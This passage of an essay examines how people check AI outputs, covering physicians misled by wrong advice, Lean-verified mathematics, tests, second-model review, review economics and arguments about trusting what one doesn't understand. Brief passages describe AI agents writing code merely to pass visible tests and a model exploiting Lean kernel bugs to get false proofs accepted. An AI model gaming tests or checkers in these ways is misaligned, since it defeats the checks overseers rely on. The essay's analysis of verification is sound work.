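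The trial is good evidence that wrong advice misleads physicians even when they have had training and are free to ignore it. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers put errors in half of the cases. It also had no group working without AI. The model may have improved the 90.5% result of the physicians who received unaltered advice, so nobody knows how many of the misled physicians would have found the right diagnosis alone. The trial therefore can't distinguish over-reliance, which a physician could have avoided, from cases that were too hard for the physician.

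*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues which suggests that expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and the error rate was high, so the results are weak evidence about any real product. But a very experienced radiologist could presumably have rated many of those mammograms correctly without help.

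A follow-up to the trial in Pakistan makes it more likely that physicians, too, had knowledge they did not use. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green-to-red signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored significantly higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The signals could warn physicians about a recommendation but did not give them a better one, so at least part of the improvement must have come from the physicians' own knowledge or the other sources they consulted.

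## What can be checked without understanding

The green-to-red signals in that trial helped physicians who could work out a better diagnosis once they had a reason to doubt the first one. Some checks require much less knowledge. A clerk can run a program's tests or look up a book title, and a computer can check a proof that nobody has read. The table lists five checks, starting with the one that requires the least understanding.

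| Check | What a pass establishes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem, as written in code, follows from the definitions | Whether it is the theorem people wanted |
| Automated tests | The program gave the expected results in the cases tried | Other cases, and whether the expected results were right |
| Looking up a source | The source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the claim and still stands |
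| Review by a second model | Another model found no fault | Faults that both models miss |
| Expert reading | A knowledgeable person found no fault | Whatever the expert skipped or did not know |

Asking a second model comes fourth because, although anyone can do it, people can't sensibly rely on the answer unless they know where that model tends to fail.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A specialist can take weeks to check a difficult paper by hand, so models can now produce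 proofs much faster than people can check them.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. No mathematician can verify every result, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and what came before. If a step depends on a plus sign that should be a minus, the kernel rejects it, and the person running the check doesn't need to know any of the mathematics.

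The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

That is only weak evidence in Lean's favour. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random mistake was more likely than not to be in one of those. The way Lean's kernel works is a much better reason to trust it. One day was also a short time to find errors, and nearly 400 manuscripts without Lean code remained.

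### Whether Lean proved the right theorem

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, lists questions to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code. The most important is whether the statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper.

The post's example is a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which claims that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

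A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrected the problem with zero but accidentally limited *n* to multiples of 4. Fermat proved the case *n* = 4, and every other multiple of 4 follows from it. Lean would accept a valid proof of this statement, but it would not be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some of OpenAI's Lean code covers less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers them all.

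The same distinction matters for the six papers that OpenAI posted in December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also matches the standard sphere smoothly. One exception is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The papers also contain broader results, including that infinitely many exceptions exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The Lean proof does not cover these broader results.

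A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a statement with a paper easily, but sometimes it is a large job. An AI system from the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones. The post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that Lean accepted the proof. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and Lean would then have rejected any proof of it.

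Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines. One person's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic had to lend them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying that the proof exploited a kernel bug and that they had a fix ready one hour after receiving a report of it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, even a false one. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed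 that a single proof could exploit both. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the developers fixed three more such problems in September, all found by testing Lean with AI.

An honest mistake, such as a wrong sign, is very unlikely to trigger a bug of this kind. But a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find one, which is a good reason to run more than one checker. The Xena post says there is no reason to expect OpenAI's papers to fail any of these tests, but adds that nobody has yet run all the tests systematically.

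### Tests, sources and a second model

Most work has no formal proof, but software at least has tests. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers used a coding agent to add three features to a program that turns plain text into web pages. All 48 attempts passed the researchers' tests, including 64 tests for the last feature. Afterwards, the typical developer scored only about 6 out of 16 on questions about the features. The tests showed that the program did what the researchers had specified, whether or not the developers understood how it worked.

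Tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Suppose an online shop's tests confirm that a customer who opens order 1017 sees the right items. Those tests will still pass if the customer can change 1017 to 1018 in the web address and read a stranger's order. Writing a test for that takes someone who knows such faults exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that Veracode, a company that sells security testing, followed more than 100 models for a year and found that AI-written code passed its security tests only 56% of the time.

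Tests can be a weaker check when the agent writes them or can see them. An agent that has misunderstood a request can write tests containing the same misunderstanding, and an agent that can see the tests may write code just to pass them. One developer in the study by Chou and colleagues wanted to write some tests that the agent could not see.

Looking up a source is just as simple, and it can show whether the source has been retracted as well as whether it exists. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a study in which Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. GPT-4o is out of date, but anyone can check a paper's page for a retraction notice without knowing any medicine. They would have to understand both the paper and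 the claim to judge whether the paper supports it.

A second model can read the source too, and it costs far less than an expert. Ma and colleagues used one to help grade the 20 notebooks in which professionals tried to predict which employees would leave. GPT-5.6 Terra proposed eight scores per notebook and cited evidence for each, then one of two human experts checked each score against the notebook.

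The experts corrected 15 of the 160 scores, so by their judgment the grader was right about 91% of the time. But most of the corrections were to scores for the validity of the predictive model, where the grader sometimes missed label leakage, the flaw that made the accuracy figures meaningless. Each notebook had one validity score out of eight, or 20 in all. Most of 15 is at least eight, so the grader was wrong on at least 40% of the validity scores and at most 5% of the other 140.

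The grader missed the flaw even though the scoring guide listed it. The notebooks' agent ran on a model from Anthropic and the grader came from OpenAI, so using another company's model did not solve the problem. The true number of mistakes may be higher than 15, because the experts saw the proposed scores before forming their own judgments.

Repeating the review with the same model gives little extra protection. Chou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade their comprehension test three times, and the three runs agreed on 354 of 368 decisions. No independent human graded the answers. High agreement shows that the model is consistent, but repeated reviews would also agree perfectly if the model missed label leakage every time.

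*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure calls for some caution.

### What an expert can add

An expert can ask whether the work answers the right question, but tests and proof checkers cover only the questions somebody thought of beforehand. In the employee study, four of the seven experts whose understanding Ma and colleagues could assess could explain what information their model used, compared with one of ten novices. Yet two thirds of the experts' trained models had label leakage, so experts can still miss faults they know enough to find.

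Reading finished work is also harder than following it as it develops. One data scientist who answered every question about the notebook correctly told the researchers that when AI builds the whole process, "it's difficult for me to go back". The participant said that someone who had explored the data personally would know immediately where to look.

Expert time is limited too. In the survey Kerner describes, half of the respondents said each developer now submits at least 25% more changes for review than before AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A firm in this position has to choose which outputs an expert will read.

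### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule helps with that choice. Let *e* be the share of outputs with an error, *c* the share of those errors that the check catches, *L* the average loss from an error that gets through, and *k* the cost of checking one output. The check pays when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

In an invented example, 2% of a firm's AI-written reports contain a serious error, each error that gets through costs the firm 5,000 dollars, and each review costs 40 dollars. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 80 dollars of losses per report, twice the cost of the review. A reviewer who catches 30% prevents 30 dollars of losses per report, so the firm would be better off without that review.

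| | Saved per report by a reviewer who catches 80% | Saved by one who catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% errors, 5,000-dollar loss | 80 dollars | 30 dollars |
| 0.2% errors, 5,000-dollar loss | 8 dollars | 3 dollars |
| 0.2% errors, 50,000-dollar loss | 80 dollars | 30 dollars |

If a better model cuts the error rate tenfold, neither reviewer is worth 40 dollars any more. But if the firm then uses the model for work in which an error costs ten times as much, each reviewer saves as much as before. Better models therefore reduce the need for checking only if people don't start giving them more important work.

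With the original figures, a reviewer has to catch at least 40% of the errors to be worth the money. Few firms know whether their reviewers catch that many. They could measure it by planting errors in some reports and counting how many the reviewers find, as Oertel and colleagues did with code.

When a firm uses several checks, *e* has to be the error rate among the outputs that reach each one. Suppose a second model, at almost no cost, catches half of the errors before the 80% reviewer sees the reports. If the reviewer still catches 80% of the remaining errors, the review now saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 40 dollars per report, exactly what it costs.

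The reviewer and the model may well find the same errors, though. If there are 100 errors, the reviewer alone might catch 80, and the model might catch 50 of those same 80. The reviewer then catches 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, and saves only 30 dollars per report. The review would be worth more than 40 dollars if the model caught mostly errors that the reviewer tends to miss.

The rule also leaves out false alarms, which cost money whenever a reviewer sends good work back. It assumes, too, that a firm can cheaply repair any error it finds.

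### One fault in many outputs

The arithmetic so far is based on errors being independent. But AI outputs can share a fault, because the same model wrote them from the same instructions or because later work builds on an earlier mistake, as happened with the three withdrawn manuscripts.

Suppose the firm produces 1,000 reports a year, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing an error. If nobody checks them, the firm can expect about 20 bad reports and 100,000 dollars in losses. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 reports contain the same fault. The expected loss is still 100,000 dollars, so the rule leads to the same decision. But the firm would lose nothing in most years and 5 million dollars in a bad one, which might bankrupt it.

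Separate errors and shared faults also call for different checks. To catch most separate errors, somebody has to read nearly all the reports, which could cost up to $40,000 a year. A shared fault is present in every report, so reading three could be enough. If a reviewer had an independent 80% chance of spotting the fault in each report, the chance of missing it in all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the reviews would cost $120.

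But the chances are probably not independent. A reviewer who has never heard of label leakage will miss it in every report. The firm is more likely to find shared faults if a few people with different training each read a handful of reports than if one person reads them all. A fault in the check itself can also affect many results. For example, a bug in Lean's kernel could affect every proof that relies on it.

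### Getting people to check

People also skip checks worth doing. The most direct remedy is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that, in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduces uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do.

In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with ordinary AI explanations in 199 people. Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore probably reject the most effective design. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

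Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The interventions were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Those people may also need the most help, if they are the most likely to accept AI advice without examining it.

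Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a route drawn through a maze makes a wrong answer easy to catch, because following a route is easier than finding one. A long paragraph defending a legal conclusion doesn't make errors easy to catch if the reader would have to redo the research to test it. This finding is consistent with the decision rule, in which a lower *k* makes more checks worthwhile.

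Another study that *AI Watchdog* describes applied the idea to data analysis. People were better at verifying and steering an analysis when it was broken into steps and assumptions they could edit. If an agent had been required to list its assumptions for the manager at the subscription business, it would have written that it counted customers who rarely log in and often complain as cancelled. The manager could have questioned that assumption without reading any code.

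Showing people where a model is uncertain helps only if those are the places that need attention. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment on code completion in which highlighting the parts a programmer would probably have to edit led to faster and better-targeted edits, while highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability did not. A model may give a low probability to each of two equally good variable names and a high probability to a wrong formula.

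A general warning is easy to give, but it doesn't identify which output is wrong. In the experiment with Boston Consulting Group's staff, consultants who received a short introduction to GPT-4 did worse on the case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong than those who received none (60.0% correct against 70.6%). According to the company's own account, the introduction had covered the tool's pitfalls. It may have made the consultants more confident in their ability to use the tool.

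Chou and colleagues tried to help developers check an agent's work by showing them how their project fits together. Eight of the 16 developers had only a chat window, and the other eight also had a map of the program beside it. The map showed the main functions as boxes and the connections between them as arrows, and it highlighted the agent's latest changes.

The effect sizes below are Cliff's delta, which is calculated by pairing every developer who had the map with every developer who did not. It is the share of pairs in which the map user had the higher value minus the share in which the map user had the lower one. Zero means no difference between the groups, and 1 or −1 means no overlap.

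| Median result | With map | Chat only | Cliff's delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.03 (−0.49 to 0.53) |
| How parts of the program relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.45 (−0.15 to 0.81) |
| Exact location of code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to 0.12) |
| Extra minutes on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

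The map made almost no difference to the main measure of understanding. Developers who had it may have learned more about how the parts relate and less about where the code is, but the intervals for both differences include zero. They also kept the map in view during the test, so some of them may have read the relationships off the screen. The clearest result was that developers without the map slowed down as the project grew, while those with it hardly did.

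All eight developers who had the map still admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Four said they would not do this in their own projects, and the other four said they would only when little was at stake or after other checks. Checking less may have been sensible in the study, where the tests were visible and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The developers also kept to their habits, typing 43 of their 47 requests to the agent into the chat even though they could have made them on the map.

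Resistance of this kind is common. Students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues also preferred the agent that left them understanding their code less well, and the typical user of the guided-hints chatbot never pressed the hint button.

### A professional rule and how well lawyers follow it

Employers and professional bodies can require checks that people would not choose to do. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association advised that lawyers could breach their duty of competence by relying on generative AI without an appropriate degree of independent verification. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. This is close to the decision rule, because the error rate depends largely on the tool, and the loss from an error depends largely on the task.

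The opinion also allows for sampling. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read every one if they have already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found the summaries accurate.

A good result is more reassuring when the test set is larger. If a tool summarizes 2% of contracts incorrectly, a lawyer who tests it on 50 has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of finding no errors. After a perfect result on 50 contracts, the lawyer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. Among 1,000 contracts, that could still mean nearly 60 bad summaries. The test also provides little evidence about kinds of contracts missing from the sample.

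The hundreds of entries concerning lawyers in Charlotin's database show that some do not check, even though courts can fine or suspend them. But nobody counts the lawyers who do check, so the share of the profession that follows the rule is unknown.

Courts could measure part of this hazard by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. Clerks could do most of the work, and Zhao and colleagues have already done something similar for scientific papers.

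Software firms have no equivalent professional rule, and many have no clear rule of their own. In the survey Kerner describes, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

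## The objection that everyone relies on things they do not understand

Hardly any programmers read the machine instructions their compiler produces. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they couldn't explain, and people with no legal training sign contracts on a solicitor's advice. If people had to understand everything they relied on, they could do very little, and much of it worse. Defenders of AI can fairly ask why a chatbot's report should be different.

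The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made a version of this argument in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He thought it a mistake to tell people always to think about what they are doing. He wrote that civilisation advances by extending the number of important operations people can perform "without thinking about them". He was writing about mathematical notation. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper follows a routine of columns and carried digits and need not think about why it works. Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times, with fresh horses, at decisive moments.

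Column multiplication provably gives the right answer for any two numbers, so a pupil who follows it without thinking loses no accuracy. Nobody can prove that a language model's market analyses will always be right, so the example does not support relying on them in the same way. People who save thought for decisive moments also need to know which moments those are, and nothing alerts them to a hidden error.

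The philosopher John Hardwig applied a similar argument to knowledge in "Epistemic Dependence", a 1985 paper. Suppose a patient has good reasons to think a doctor has good reasons for believing a lump is harmless. Hardwig argued that the patient then has good reasons to believe it too, even though the patient has none of the doctor's evidence and might not be able to follow it. A patient who read about lumps for a month and then overruled the doctor would probably replace a better judgment with a worse one, so it can be more rational to trust an expert than to think for oneself. Experts also depend on each other this way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

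The patient does need good reasons for trusting the doctor. In a 1991 paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge", Hardwig wrote that experts must be honest, competent, careful, and aware of the limits of their knowledge. Patients can partly judge these qualities without knowing any medicine, for instance by noticing whether a doctor refers difficult cases to a specialist. Current models are competent at many tasks, but they are weaker at recognizing the limits of their knowledge, since most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined reward a guess over "I don't know".

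### When the AI is the better judge

Hardwig's argument gets stronger when the AI is measurably better than the person who would check it. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a diagnosis by simulating a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
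|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) noted in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, that most previous tests had given models a tidy written case or multiple-choice questions. In their simulation, the physician or the AI starts with a short description of the patient and must ask for everything else, such as the patient's history or a scan. A second language model holds the case file and releases only what the physician or the AI requests.

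The journal picks cases because they are unusual, so 36% doesn't measure how often doctors are right on an ordinary day. The simulation ended with a diagnosis, so it can't show whether any patient would have recovered sooner. The physicians were also generalists working alone. A hospital would send many of the hard cases to specialists, and a team of them might close much of the gap. But patients in an emergency department often see a generalist first, and the system was 33 points ahead of the generalists on the hard cases.

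Human judgment can add errors. Suppose a physician who is right in 36% of cases overrules an AI that is right in 83%, and does so in 30 cases out of 100, chosen no better than at random. The AI's answer stands in the other 70 cases and is right in about 58 of them. The physician is right in about 11 of the 30. Together they are right in about 69 cases, compared with 83 for the AI alone.

The physician would do better than the AI alone only if less than 36% of the AI answers they overruled were right, compared with 83% of all its answers. This assumes that the physician is equally accurate in every case. Judging by the experiments on confidence, few people can pick out errors that well. But a physician with doubts can also order another test, which may improve on both opinions.

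Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined how people and AI do together in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The average hides a split, which two of the experiments illustrate:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
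|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Adding people lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but the combination beat both when the people were better. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while creative tasks, such as writing, showed signs of a gain. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and all the experiments were published before mid-2023.

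So the objection is right about some important cases. If a hospital knows that an AI diagnoses a certain kind of patient better than its doctors do, telling the doctors to use their own judgment may harm patients. But the hospital can learn this only from cases where somebody has established the right answer. The manager who wanted to predict cancellations had no such cases, so nobody could tell whether the agent was better than a guess.

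### Who understands the thing and answers for it

Critics reply that even if a programmer doesn't understand the compiler, its developers do. This is true of compilers but not of all medicines. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane and his colleagues explained in 1971 how it reduces inflammation, and researchers still haven't fully explained how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Patients were right to accept both, because doctors had seen what happened to a great many earlier patients. An explanation helps predict harm in new conditions, but people can safely rely on something without one.

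The other half of the reply, that someone is accountable for the product, is stronger. A drug company must produce evidence before selling a drug and may have to pay if the drug injures people, so the party with the most data also has a strong reason to look for faults. With AI, responsibility has mostly fallen on whoever delivered the work. The Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers who signed the false briefs, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. That is fair to the clients, but the people held responsible may not be able to find the faults.

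Better models alone won't change this, since contracts and laws decide who pays. A developer confident in its model's ability to read contracts, for example, could accept liability for the model's mistakes. Its customers would then have a reason to trust the model even if they didn't understand it.

### Whether the failures stay the same

Compilers make hidden errors too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs by testing compilers on randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from a valid program at least once.

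Programmers still have good reason to trust compilers, because compiler bugs are rare in ordinary use and consistent. The same version of a compiler, given the same program and settings, normally produces the same result. Once someone reports a bug, others can avoid it, and a fix usually lasts. A language model may answer the same question differently if a user rewords it, and developers replace models quickly. For example, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

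Frequent replacement matters because it takes a long record to show that errors are rare. As with the lawyer's sample of 50 contracts, finding no errors in *n* outputs rules out only error rates above about 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 flawless outputs to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. A firm that checked 20 outputs a day would need 150 working days, and by then its supplier might have replaced the model.

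A firm can keep an old version for as long as the supplier offers it, or test every new version on a saved set of questions with known answers. Both are practical for well-defined work. As models improve, the reply loses some force because errors do less total harm. But rarer errors also take more checking to measure. Showing that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 outputs and finding no errors.

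### A record for this kind of use

A good record in one use can mislead people about another. From 1957 a German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and it seemed remarkably safe for adults. The company based its confidence on that evidence, which did not show whether the drug was safe for a fetus. Pregnant women then took it, some for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severe birth defects.

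MAI-DxO has a record in simulated diagnosis, and Microsoft next plans to test it with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it will help determine who in the emergency waiting room needs care first. That is a different task from naming a disease. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were very accurate at giving the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones. Doctors need that list early, when they have to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out.

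In another 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, some using real emergency cases. Epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), still recommends treating such models as an aid until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

This reply will probably weaken faster than the others, at least where people eventually learn the right answer. Hospitals find out what was wrong with many of their patients, and subscription businesses find out who cancelled, so both can build a track record for the AI they use. Machine-checked proofs don't need a track record, because the computer checks each one. Nobody may ever learn whether the advice in a strategy memo was good, so a thousand satisfied readers would be little evidence that the AI advises well. A track record is particularly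 hard to establish for general-purpose chatbots, because the same product writes memos, reads scans and drafts contracts, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others.

### Training the next experts

Hardwig's patient could trust the doctor because somebody had trained the doctor. If AI takes over the work beginners learn from, there may be fewer experts to trust later. It is less clear whether experienced people lose skills they already have, because the colonoscopy studies found conflicting results.

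Experts are also needed to evaluate the AI. Microsoft could score its system at 83% only because physicians had already diagnosed those 304 patients. A hospital that no longer employed anyone who could make such diagnoses could tell whether next year's version was better or worse only by waiting to see how patients fared.

But a society may not need many such people. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem. Atomic clocks and GPS mean it now takes no expertise, he notes, and nobody mourns the change. But the United States Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The navy wanted some people to have the old skill in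 reserve while everyone else went on using satellites.

The reply therefore holds for current AI, which still needs expert checking in many fields, but it applies to fewer cases as AI improves. It won't disappear, because even a small reserve of experts has to be trained. Navigators can get practice with a sextant in a few weeks of lessons, but a senior lawyer's judgment comes from years of ordinary cases, and firms have little reason to pay juniors for work that an AI does better.

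### Understanding for its own sake

People might lose something by relying on AI even if it never made a mistake. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). According to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026), they published it on 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems.

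The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights", which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of results will crowd out the slow work of absorbing them. They also worry about plagiarism, because companies announce solutions too quickly to credit earlier work properly. They say AI could still speed up genuine understanding if the people in control of it choose well.

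The idea that mathematics exists for human understanding is much older than generative AI. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces it to William Thurston, a Fields medallist who preferred to ask how mathematicians advance understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood, and no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. He argues that expertise is selective, so building on machine-checked proofs would give mathematicians more to work with. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because a useful truth remains useful even if no one understands it.

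The objection is right about individuals, but it doesn't settle whether mathematics as a whole can rely on proofs nobody understands. When a mathematician borrows a theorem, usually someone else has understood the proof, as in Hardwig's physics collaboration. If an AI wrote the proof and only a computer checked it, there may be nobody who understands it. The theorem would be just as reliable, but nobody would have gained the insight that the medallists care about.

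The other response in Proofs and Prompts is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who also shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for. Doğan complains that universities have for decades rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing papers. This is a good criticism of the declaration, though it gives mathematicians no reason to want less understanding. Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways. If models learn to explain their proofs well, they could supply much of what the medallists fear losing.

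An explanation may still not replace the attempt. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between neighbours, then at the differences between those:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

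He found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He never got near a proof of the theorem, but he learned a lot. If a chatbot had told him the answer at the start, he might have avoided the failure but missed the discovery. The economist Joshua Gans, who hasn't been to a library for decades, describes a similar loss in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026): people who looked for a book in a library often found a better one beside it, which doesn't happen when they search online.

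Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but a boy who hadn't heard of his proof still learned something from working on the problem. People can likewise learn from working on problems that an AI has solved, as students always have with problems their teachers have solved. Professional mathematicians are in a harder position, because universities pay them largely for being first.

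How much not understanding the output matters depends on why people wanted the work done. In the earlier formula, it lowers *G*, the gain from each output, but doesn't change the number of errors. An engineer who needs a theorem to design an antenna gets the full benefit of a correct proof that nobody has read, while a mathematician who wanted to know why the theorem is true gets only part of that benefit.
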